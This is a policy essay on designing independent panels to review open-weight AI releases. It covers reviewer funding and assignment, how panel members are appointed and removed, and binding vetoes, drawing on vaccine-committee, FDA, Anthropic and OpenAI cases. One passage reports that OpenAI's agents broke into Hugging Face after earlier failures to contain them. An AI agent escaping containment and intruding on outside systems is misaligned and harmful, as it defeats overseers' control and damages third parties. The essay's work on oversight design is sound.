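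Not all of this would carry over to model weights. A second laboratory could repeat a malicious fine-tuning test and compare the scores, just as a second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and get a comparable number. But whether a score justifies withholding the weights is a matter of judgment, and two honest panels could disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the back-check would therefore suit the testers who produce the scores, but it would mostly reward panel members for guessing what the other panel would decide.

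### The defence of developer payment

Supporters of developer payment can argue that it makes review faster. The four independent IRBs that gave GAO figures took about a week to begin reviewing a study, while three boards attached to institutions took between three and eight weeks. Final approval took about three weeks at two independent boards and 18 weeks at two attached ones. These are very small samples, but most of the experts GAO interviewed also considered independent boards efficient. A 15-week difference would matter to an AI developer, because competitors might overtake its model in that time.

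The experts explained that independent boards often meet at least once a week, pay their members and employ more staff, while university boards rely largely on unpaid volunteers with other jobs. A release panel could have all these advantages without letting the developer choose its members. It would need enough money, which a levy could provide.

The second advantage of having developers pay is that it needs no public budget, which matters in the United States, where public money for testing is short. This is a reason to charge developers, but not to let them pick their reviewers. Gujarat's permanent scheme charges the plants and gives them no say in who audits them.

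The strongest argument for letting developers choose and pay their reviewers is that reviewers have reputations to protect. Approval from a reviewer known to approve everything would reassure no one, so a developer that wants to convince customers or regulators should be willing to pay more for a strict one. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also accept that reputation should work better in a market with a few large firms, which have more to lose.

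Yet a reviewer's reputation suffers only when someone discovers the mistakes. In Gujarat's old audit market, almost three in ten pollution readings were false reports of compliance. The few large, long-established agencies that dominated credit ratings before 2008 gave out thousands of inaccurate ratings. Bond defaults are public, but they came too late to prevent this. Harm from open weights is harder to trace, so a careless reviewer could keep a good name for years.

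### Remedies for a release panel

Bond investors sometimes pay for their own ratings because their money is at stake. People who download a free model are unlikely to pay for a study of the danger it poses to strangers, so the money will probably have to come from developers or the public. The main remedies limit what a developer can do with its payments.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What a developer could still do |
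|---|---|---|
| A pooled levy | Withholding the fee because of a ruling | Pick a lenient reviewer, or leave the pool if membership is voluntary |
| Assignment by lot | Picking a lenient reviewer and rewarding it with repeat work | Offer the reviewer consulting work or a job |
| Fixed fees | Bargaining the price down until nobody can afford to do the tests, or paying extra for an approval | Benefit from sloppy work, unless someone repeats the tests |
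| A ban on switching after a refusal | Taking a rejected model to another reviewer | Start with a lenient reviewer, or withdraw before the ruling |
| Disclosure of earlier refusals | Hiding a refusal from the next reviewer | Switch anyway and accept the embarrassment |

Assigning reviewers by lot helps the most, because it removes the connection between a ruling and the reviewer's future income. A levy alone would not do this. If developers paid into a common fund but still chose their own reviewers, lenient firms would get more work and more of the fund's money. The Gujarat trial did not test a levy, since the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves. But a levy would help a panel that has no fixed client, and it could charge developers according to revenue, so that a small laboratory would not have to pay $2 million to publish one model.

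A fixed fee has to cover the cost of the work, so a release panel needs a scale of fees, because testing a large model for several kinds of danger costs far more than testing a small one for a single danger. The body that sets the scale could check it each year against the bills from a few reviews. To discourage shortcuts, it could also have a second laboratory repeat one review in five, as in Gujarat, before the developer publishes the weights. Anderljung and colleagues suggest having several independent teams test the same model and rewarding those that find flaws. That would make testers more thorough, but a team paid only for finding flaws has a reason to exaggerate them, so the repeat tests would still be useful.

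The ban on switching has to apply from the moment the developer submits a model. GAO's investigators withdrew their study plan from the two stricter boards before the boards had finished reviewing it, and a real company could do the same to avoid a formal refusal. The rule should also cover later versions of the model, or a developer could train it a little further, rename it and start again. But a complete ban would leave the developer with no remedy if the reviewer made a mistake. The rule could instead allow one appeal to a second reviewer, chosen at random, who would read the first ruling before deciding.

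Disclosure of refusals is the cheapest remedy and the only one in the table that could work while developers still choose their reviewers. Developers could have to state on each application form whether anyone else had reviewed the model, with a penalty for lying. A reviewer that knew about an earlier refusal would look more closely at its cause and would find it harder to plead ignorance later. Disclosure should cover withdrawn applications for the same reason that the ban should.

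Most of these remedies work best when backed by law, but developers could adopt a weaker version by contract. A developer could commit to five reviews in advance, put the fees for all of them into an account it cannot draw on, and accept a reviewer chosen by lot for each one. In the invented example, a refusal would then cost the reviewer nothing until the contract came up for renewal. Meta's trust has the same limit, as the Oversight Board found when Meta reportedly cut the board's funding. The six companies that signed the White House accord could share a pool of auditors and choose from it by lot without waiting for Congress.

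A random draw of AI reviewers would also have fewer names in it than Gujarat's, where 42 audit firms took part in the trial's first year. Some reviewers would be excluded because they worked for the developer or one of its rivals, and others because they lacked the right expertise in biology or computer security. If only three names were left, the developer could guess who they were and court all of them. Whoever decides which reviewers enter the draw would therefore have much of the influence that the developer had given up.

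## How members are appointed, kept and removed

Drawing reviewers by lot and paying them a fixed fee protects their income, but a panel member can still lose their seat. Whoever appoints the members can pick sympathetic ones, decline to reappoint a critic, or dismiss everyone and appoint a new panel. A member who expects to be replaced may give in before anyone applies pressure. Courts, regulators and central banks have long faced the same problem, and a release panel could borrow their rules.

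| Rule | How it would work on a release panel | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination by several bodies | A scientific academy, a standards body and a health agency each fill some of the seats | A developer that funds the nominating bodies |
| Staggered fixed terms | Members' terms end in different years | Adding new seats and filling them with allies |
| No renewal | Each member serves one term only | Members hoping for a job with the developer afterwards |
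| Removal for cause | Nobody can dismiss a member over a ruling | A false or trivial accusation of misconduct |
| Cooling-off periods | Members must have left the industry some time before they join, and must wait before they go back | Research grants, or a job offer timed for the end of the wait |
| Disclosure of interests | Members publish their shareholdings, grants and clients | Members acting on the interests they have disclosed |
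| Filling of vacancies by the panel | The remaining members elect the new ones | Members choosing people who think as they do |

Staggered terms slow a takeover of the panel. Suppose a panel has nine members with six-year terms, and three terms end every two years. A hostile appointer would control three seats after two years and would have to wait four years for a majority. But if members could serve again, the three whose terms were about to end would have a reason to please the appointer. The European Union's scientific panel has this weakness because its members serve renewable two-year terms.

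Members' technical skills can also become outdated during long terms. Someone who joined a panel six years ago would have learned the field on much weaker models. This matters less if the panel has technical staff who run the tests, because the members then need good judgement more than current laboratory skills.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). If the CDC's director accepts a recommendation, most private insurers have to cover the vaccine. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee.

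In its announcement, HHS (2025), Kennedy's department gave two reasons for removing the members. Kennedy said the committee would no longer be a "rubber stamp" for industry profits. The department also complained that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, which would have kept the new administration from choosing a majority until 2028. Word & Brown's *RFK Jr.'s HHS Ousts Entire Roster Of CDC Vaccine Expert Committee* (2025) pointed out that the announcement gave no specifics about anyone's conflicts of interest. Before Kennedy's confirmation, Senator Bill Cassidy had told the Senate that Kennedy had promised to maintain the committee "without changes", but that promise had no legal force.

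The complaint about 2028 has some merit, because filling 13 of 17 seats in one year is poor staggering. If the seats had come up evenly over four years, the new administration could have chosen a majority by 2027 at the latest without dismissing anyone. Filling most of a panel at once gives the next appointer an excuse to dismiss the whole panel.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups were already suing over Kennedy's vaccine policy when they challenged the new appointments under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees that advise federal agencies to be balanced. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that they would probably win, and he suspended 13 of the 15 current appointments and the votes the new committee had taken. He wrote that the government had replaced the members without the rigorous screening it had used for decades, and he called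 some of the new members "distinctly unqualified", according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026).

The judge did not reinstate the 17 former members, so the committee had no quorum. BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy's changes to ACIP, vaccine schedules* quotes his order: "How can a committee meet without nearly the entirety of its membership?" The committee has not met since December 2025. The Food and Drug Administration approved a new flu vaccine on 5 August 2026, but at least one man had to pay $40 for it because his insurer wanted the committee to recommend it first. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* reports that if the recommendation comes in January 2027, many insurers may not have to cover the vaccine until January 2029.

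A developer could benefit more from an empty release panel than from a friendly one. If the developer may publish whenever the panel lacks a quorum, anyone who can dismiss the members can in effect approve the model. The panel's rules could prevent this by keeping outgoing members in their seats until properly chosen successors arrive. They could also let the remaining members fill any seat that stays vacant for more than, say, 60 days.

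The government appealed against the suspension of the appointments. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), argued that the appointments alone had harmed nobody, because the committee's advice binds no one until the CDC's director adopts it. They also objected to a judge checking each member's credentials without first identifying a legal standard. At the hearing on 6 October, some appeal judges also doubted the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". The appeal was still pending later that month, when the department began seeking nominations for new members, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in the anti-vaccine newsletter tdefender.

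If the appeal court accepts the first argument, opponents of a stacked advisory committee may have to wait until an official acts on its advice. A court can still suspend a vaccine decision at that point, but open weights could be uploaded the same day the official approves their release. A law creating a release panel should therefore specify who can challenge an appointment and let them do so before the new member hears a case. It should also list the expertise each seat requires, which would give a judge a more specific standard to apply than a general requirement for balance.

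In 2021, before Kennedy's removals, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, Michael Regan, removed the members of two of the agency's science committees. Some of them sued under the same law and lost. *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, by Malone and Malone, cites this as a precedent for what Kennedy did. The paper isn't neutral, since Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees, but the precedent is a problem for anyone who relies on the balance rule, because an administration that screened its replacements properly might be able to remove a whole committee and win in court.

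### What a federal law can still promise

The law that creates a panel can protect its members by allowing their removal only for cause. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court made this protection much harder for the federal government to provide.

The case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, began in March 2025, when President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By law, a president could remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In his letters, Trump accused the two of none of these and wrote that their continued service would be "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", as NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* reported. The Supreme Court sided with Trump 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits on removal,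 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to the law firm Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. A federal release panel that could order a developer to withhold its weights would very probably exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its members over their decisions. A panel that only advised might fall outside the ruling. Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. A panel attached to Congress could test models and publish its findings, but it probably could not enforce them.

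A panel with binding powers could also lose the protection of the balance rule. In February 2026, before his main ruling, Murphy asked both sides in the vaccine case whether that rule applied to ACIP. His *Scheduling Order* (2026) pointed to a similar health panel that, according to the Supreme Court, stopped being an advisory committee once Congress let it issue binding recommendations. The medical groups answered that ACIP still only advises. That would not be true of a release panel with binding powers, so unless Congress wrote a separate balance rule for it, the president might be able to dismiss its members and replace them with people from one side.

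Roberts defended the ruling by arguing that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, so that the president can answer to voters. This is the best argument against secure tenure on any public panel, and it is especially strong for a panel that could stop a company from publishing. Supporters of tenure can reply that voters would still influence the panel through regular new appointments and could change its powers by law. Voters would lose only the ability to change the outcome of a case by firing the people hearing it.

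On the same day, the court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while she challenges her dismissal (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Trump had fired her for cause, but the court held that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Her case shows why a rule on removal for cause needs a procedure. The accused member should hear the evidence, be able to answer it, and keep the seat until someone other than the accuser has decided. Otherwise, an accusation made a week before a vote could keep the member from voting.

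*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal constitution. It does not on its face prevent California or Illinois from protecting the members of a state panel from dismissal, and it does not apply to a private panel whose members hold their seats under a contract or a trust. Most of the federal proposals of 2026 would also be unaffected, because they give the power to stop a release to a cabinet secretary, whom the president can already dismiss.

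### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust is the best-known attempt by an AI company to give outsiders lasting power over it. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove directors, but it does not review models. If managers released a model despite a release panel's objection, a trust like this could replace the directors who had allowed it, but the weights would already be public.

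Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected new trustees, so the trust meets one of Yoshino and Lemos's conditions, that an oversight body should control its own membership.

The one-year terms that Yoshino and Lemos criticise are less dangerous than they sound, because the other trustees, not Anthropic's managers, decide whether a trustee returns. But a trustee who disagreed with the others could lose their seat within a year, and no one would have to give a reason. Longer terms would better protect dissent, which is valuable on a body of five people who choose one another.

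The shareholders' powers are a more serious weakness. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defends this by saying that the trust is an experiment and that experiments like it are rarely right on the first try. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, but the company's description doesn't give the percentages and the governing agreement is unpublished, so outsiders can't work out how many investors would have to agree. A release panel could keep this kind of flexibility at less risk if amendments took effect only after a year and never applied to a model already under review. Shareholders could then correct a bad design, but couldn't change the rules to get a particular model released.

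One of the trust's 2026 appointments tests its rules on outside work. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had become a trustee. Later that year he left the trust to become the company's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations. Anthropic said the trust would choose his successor in the normal way.

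Nothing public suggests that Cuéllar favoured the company as a trustee, and his long career in law and government fits the new job. The concern is that his successors may now expect similar offers. Trustees help choose the directors who oversee Anthropic's managers, and those managers can evidently offer a trustee a senior post within a year. Having no financial interest in the company while in office does not remove the incentive to please the managers. Anthropic's description mentions no cooling-off period. A release panel would need one, perhaps lasting two years, during which former members could not work for any developer they had reviewed or for its competitors. The panel would probably have to pay them for part of that time, or few people with good industry prospects would agree to serve.

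### Members who know enough and owe nothing

Every conflict-of-interest rule shrinks the already small pool of possible members. Hatheway's figure for new AI PhDs who join the private sector counts only jobs, but many of the remaining researchers have grants or free computing from a developer, shares from an old job, or a spouse who works for a developer. Some have built their careers on warning about open weights or promoting them, which no disclosure form would reveal as a conflict.

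Disclosure is the usual first step, but it does little by itself. When a new UN scientific panel on AI published its first report in 2026, it named the three governments and one private fund that paid for it. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) responded that naming donors "is not the same as managing their influence" and asked for a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules about when members must step aside. If a separate committee judged conflicts on evidence, an appointer also couldn't use a vague accusation to remove the whole panel. Kennedy accused 17 people of serving industry and removed them himself.

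The simplest rule for that committee to apply is to exclude anyone with a current or recent tie to any developer. This is easy to explain to the public, and the EU managed to fill its panel under a similar rule. The danger is that the panel will be independent but lack expertise. Kennedy justified replacing an entire panel by the need for unbiased advisers, and a judge then found that some of the replacements lacked the expertise the work required. He could presumably have found people who were both unbiased and qualified, but that gets harder as a rule forbids more kinds of tie.

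Recusal keeps more experts on the panel, because a member with ties to one developer sits out only that developer's cases. This works well if members' ties are spread over many companies, but in AI they may be concentrated in a few. On a panel of nine with a quorum of six, four members with ties to the same company would leave five to hear its case, one too few. A rule that covers only ties to the developer would also miss a member who owns shares in a company that sells closed models, and who would profit if the panel kept an open model off the market. The rule would have to cover interests in competitors too, and some members could then rarely sit.

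A mixed panel gives some seats to people from the industry, as Liang and colleagues proposed for their Stanford board. But if industry members vote, they need to win over only a few others to control the result. It seems better to let them explain and answer questions but not vote, as biosafety committees do with scientists whose projects they review. The voting members could then meet the strict standard. They would still depend on what the industry experts told them, so they should hear from people at more than one company and have technical staff who can check the answers.

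Staff could face looser rules than members. A good tester has probably worked at a developer recently, and a long cooling-off period would exclude the people with the most current skills. Repeating a test can catch a tester's false result but not a member's biased judgement, so the strictest rules should apply to the members, who vote.

### Secure seats and nothing to decide

These rules protect a member's seat but don't guarantee that the member will have anything to rule on. On 5 January 2026 the CDC bypassed ACIP when it cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children, even though Kennedy had by then been appointing the committee's members for months. Murphy counted this as a legal violation separate from the appointments. Meta has likewise referred fewer cases to its Oversight Board, whose members it cannot dismiss.

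A developer could do the same to a release panel more quietly. It could describe a new model as a minor update, release it through a subsidiary, or send the panel only models that were sure to pass. The members would keep their seats and salaries, and might be reluctant to risk them by complaining. Requiring developers to submit every model above a set level of capability would help, but someone would have to notice when a developer evaded the rule. Twice a year, the panel could list all the weights the developer had released and mark those it had reviewed. Outsiders could then test the others and report any that the panel should have reviewed.

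## Whether rulings should bind

Even if panel members have secure seats, a developer may still publish a model they objected to. The panel's authority determines whether doing so is lawful. If it is unlawful, enforcement depends on who can take the developer to court.

### A scale of authority

A developer can promise to follow a panel's rulings, but if nothing enforces the promise, the developer can change its mind on the day of the release. Giving a panel more authority requires a stronger legal instrument.

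| Authority | What the developer must do if the panel objects | What makes it hold | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | Publicity, if the panel may speak before the release | Nobody in court, though staff, customers and journalists can complain |
| Comply or explain | Follow the advice, or publish its reasons before the weights | A contract or a disclosure law | The panel, or an attorney general |
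| Suspensive veto | Wait for a fixed time, or until it meets stated conditions | A contract, the company's charter or a licence condition | The panel, the company's directors or the licensing agency |
| Final veto | Keep the weights private | A statute, or a licence condition that rests on one | A regulator or attorney general, through the courts |

A contract is the quickest way to make the panel's rulings binding. Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence of breaking one is liability, so a developer could release the model anyway if it expected to earn more from the release than it would owe. A judge can sometimes order a company to keep its promise, but the panel would have to get that order before the model is uploaded. The contract should therefore require the developer to tell the panel the release date in advance and give the panel the right to go to court immediately.

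Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a laboratory facing a costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction. They want the contract to set out what happens in each case, and they want insurers, cloud providers and customers to deal only with laboratories that accept supervision.

A company could also write the panel's power into its charter. Its directors could then require managers to respect that power, but whoever can amend the charter could remove it. A licence condition would be harder to escape, but American developers don't currently need a licence to publish weights, so legislators would first have to require one.

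A statute covers even developers that never agreed to be bound, but an official has to enforce it. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine.

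Some arrangements fall between the levels in the table. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting a company's directors override its ethics board by the same majority that the board reached. If a panel of nine voted 7–2 against a release, seven of nine directors would have to vote to go ahead. This would give more weight to a nearly unanimous panel than to a divided one, but it would be weak protection at a company whose directors usually agree with the chief executive.

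### The case for binding force

A panel can end a delay that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can undo a release, so whoever decides has reason to be cautious. One reason to make the panel's rulings binding is that the developer has less incentive to be cautious, since it bears most of the losses from a delay but little of the harm from a disaster.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a three-month delay would cost the developer $20 million in lost business and everyone else $10 million in lost use of the model. If the model is dangerous, publishing it now would cause $1.5 billion of harm that the delay would prevent. The developer would pay $50 million of that. Counting everyone's costs, the delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is more than:

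$30 million ÷ $1.5 billion = 2 percent

A developer that counted only its own costs would wait only if the chance were more than:

$20 million ÷ $50 million = 40 percent

If the panel put the chance at 10 percent, the developer could believe the estimate and still publish, because its expected share of the harm would be $5 million and waiting would cost it $20 million. An advisory panel would change that decision only if ignoring its advice cost the developer at least $15 million in bad publicity, whereas a suspensive veto would delay the release regardless.

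Binding rulings could also help a cautious developer, whose managers could tell investors that they had no choice. This works best if its competitors are bound too. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the power to stop a release should take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed up, as with a treaty.

A panel can still fail to use its power. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but had not used the strongest one by the time the bank collapsed in 2023. They propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that others can review them. A release panel could do the same for each model it allows to be released.

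### The case against binding force

A company that has to obey a panel has more reason to limit what the panel can decide. Meta agreed to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but the board can only make recommendations on policy. A developer might likewise give a panel a veto over its small models but only an advisory role on its most capable one.

A government has more reason to care who sits on a panel if the panel's rulings are binding. The US health secretary replaced every member of the federal vaccine advisory committee, whose advice affected what insurers had to cover. This example is only suggestive, because he disagreed with the committee about vaccines and might have replaced its members even if it had had less power.

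Litigation is a more predictable problem with binding rulings. A developer has little reason to sue over advice it can ignore, but it might well sue over a ruling that cost it $20 million. The panel would need lawyers, and its members would need protection from personal liability. Members might also avoid blocking a model's release if its developer could afford a long case.

Panel members might also refuse releases too often. People will blame a panel that approves a model later used in an attack, but few will notice the research that nobody did because a safe model stayed private. In the invented example, the members lose nothing from a delay, so they might insist on one even if the danger were far below 2 percent.

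Voting becomes harder when the result binds. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* searched transcripts from the US drug regulator's cancer committee for members who said they had struggled with a yes-or-no question. An official who receives such a vote as advice can take the members' doubts into account, but if the vote is binding, a hesitant yes has the same effect as a confident one. A release panel with a veto should at least be able to choose delay, conditions or hosted access instead.

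The most fundamental objection to binding rulings is that they would have experts make value judgments for the public. A virologist can estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but that expertise doesn't give them the right to decide how much of that danger the public should accept in exchange for cheaper software or faster medical research. No legislature has set a limit on that risk, so a panel with a final veto would set the limit itself.

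A suspensive veto largely avoids this problem. The panel could only delay the release, and someone answerable to the public would make the final decision. But if no such person has the legal power to act, the developer can publish when the delay runs out.

### How often the US drug regulator follows its advisers

The best data on whether agencies follow non-binding votes comes from the committees that advise the FDA on drugs. Most members are outside experts, and some represent patients, consumers or industry. The committees usually meet in public and vote on questions such as whether the FDA should approve a drug.

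*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) covers 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on drugs and other medical products. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22 percent of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter. It was more likely to depart from a divided committee than from a united one. But on safety measures for products already on sale, the agency was often more lenient than the committee. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the FDA went against the committee after 13 of 27 such meetings, and in 12 of those cases it did not take the recommended step within a year.

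Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked at 409 advisory committee meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88 percent of the votes they could compare, but the direction of the disagreements changed over time. One year after votes on new drugs, the agency had not approved 22 that the committees favoured and had approved 8 that they opposed. By November 2022, it had approved 20 of the 60 opposed drugs and all but 5 of the favoured ones.

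Among drugs that the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. For these drugs, the delay after an unfavourable vote was roughly what a suspensive veto would impose. Companies could use the time to gather more evidence, so a late approval doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. But the agency rarely asked the committee to review the new evidence. In the six cases where it did hold a second vote on a drug that a committee had opposed, the committee changed its mind. A release panel that delays a model should get to see the new tests before the delay ends.

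The FDA did not always follow its committees' advice to wait. Committees voted that it should delay approving two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until it had the results of further trials, but the agency approved both before the results were available.

The FDA may agree with its committees so often because they persuade it, because they predict what it was going to do anyway, or because it arranges meetings to get the answer it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* partly tests the last explanation by comparing the votes of temporary and permanent members. About half of the committee members were temporary. Their votes matched the FDA's action in 87.5 percent of meetings, compared with 80.7 percent for permanent members, but the difference could be due to chance.

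The FDA has also consulted its committees less. Their meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the share of new drugs reviewed by a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021. Advisory bodies can therefore lose their work too, and a panel that gives up binding power to keep a broad mandate may lose the mandate anyway.

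The best-known disagreement was over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The committee voted almost unanimously against it in November 2020, but the FDA approved it in June 2021. The agency based its approval on the drug's ability to clear amyloid plaques from the brain, which it had not asked the committee to vote on. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. The resignations drew attention to the decision but did not reverse it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then largely limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

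Medicare could correct the FDA's decision on aducanumab because somebody had to keep paying for the drug. Once a model's weights are released, people can copy them for free, so no payer could correct a mistaken release in the same way. The FDA also had no financial interest in selling aducanumab. If a regulator departs from advice in 12 to 22 percent of cases, a developer judging its own product would probably do so more often, especially when the advice was to withhold a valuable model.

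### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has given a few of its directors the power to stop a release. It set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter became chair that September. OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved". This suspensive veto depended on the company's own rules. According to The Decoder, the committee held the power along with the full board.

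In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware turned it into something firmer. OpenAI wanted to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit parent. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's position:

- It belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair cannot be a director of the company.
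- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- When its members decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders.

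Under the memorandum, disputes go to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. Delaware's attorney general also has a role, as under state law she represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

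On paper the committee has something close to a final veto, and public officials can defend its right to use that veto. But they cannot easily make the committee block a release, because OpenAI would not obviously have broken the agreement if the committee approved a dangerous one. The nonprofit must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not specify what the attorney general could do about such a change.

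The committee appears to have used its power. According to a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He also said there had been no pushback. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a release that managers badly wanted.

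Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Part-time directors without staff would depend on the company's managers to tell them what was wrong with a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the agents. As of early September, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director by late October.

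Other developers may be hard to bind in the same way. The attorneys general could demand these terms because OpenAI was a nonprofit and needed them not to object to its plans. Meta, for example, has always been a for-profit company, so a state would need a new law to get the same power over its releases.

### A panel to verify a claim of AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft announced another kind of binding panel in the same month. If OpenAI declared that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, and its share of OpenAI's revenue, depended on the panel's decision.

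Each company had a reason to want a referee, because it stood to lose money if the other decided the question alone, and each could sue if the other ignored the verdict. A contract between a developer and a release panel lacks this balance, since the people a dangerous model might harm are not parties to it and usually can't enforce it. Two companies that create a panel by contract can also agree to abolish it without anyone else's consent. A release panel's contract could require the consent of an outside body, as OpenAI's agreement with California does.

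### When the panel misses its deadline

A panel's rules also have to set out what happens if the panel does not rule in time. The FDA uses opposite defaults at different stages. A company may generally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. The agency can halt a trial that goes badly, so the risk of letting it start by default is limited. Publishing weights is more like selling the drug, except that a regulator can take a drug off the market but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

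| What happens if the panel is late | Who gains from delay | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may publish | The developer, which can hand over evidence late or bury the panel in documents | The clock starts only when the file is complete |
| The weights stay private | Competitors, and members who want to avoid a difficult decision | A court can order the panel to rule within days |
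| The panel gets one extension, then the developer may publish | The developer, but it has to wait longer | The panel must publish its reasons for the extension |
| A substitute panel decides | The developer, if it expects the substitute to be more lenient | Someone outside the developer draws the substitute by lot |
| The developer may offer hosted access but not the weights | Developers that earn money from hosting, at the expense of users who need the weights | The arrangement ends on a fixed date, when a substitute panel must rule |

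OpenAI's agreement with California is a good model for deciding when a review period should start. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain corporate changes, such as a change of control. A notice that lacks required information counts as not filed, so OpenAI gains nothing by omitting it. The attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. If a release panel could reject incomplete notices in the same way, its requests for information would need a limit, because it could otherwise delay a decision indefinitely by asking for more documents. The panel could have five working days to list everything missing, and after that it could ask only for information that new test results had made necessary.

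Emergencies need a different default. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only their independent body could extend. On a release panel, the chair alone might be able to halt an upload for three days, and the stop would lapse unless the other members voted to continue it. A nervous or hostile chair acting alone could then delay the release by no more than three days.

The rules should also cover tied votes. Daval and colleagues found five tied FDA committee votes on whether to approve a drug or a new use for one, and the agency later granted approval in four of those cases. A release panel with an even number of members present could also tie, and if the rules didn't cover ties, a developer would assume it could release the weights. For a model above the review threshold, the safer default is to allow hosted access while a substitute panel decides about the weights.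 The developer would still earn some money from the model and learn how people misuse it, and the substitute panel could use evidence of that misuse in its ruling.

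## What reviewers are allowed to see and test

A panel that can delay a release still has to find out whether the model is dangerous, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The closest precedent for such a panel is the outside review that OpenAI arranged before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It consulted METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats; and the researcher Daniel Kang. Their advice improved OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI chose what they saw and limited what they could recommend.

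### Testing the worst case

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* measured what gpt-oss could do after malicious fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models had typically estimated the danger of a release by how often the model refused unsafe requests.

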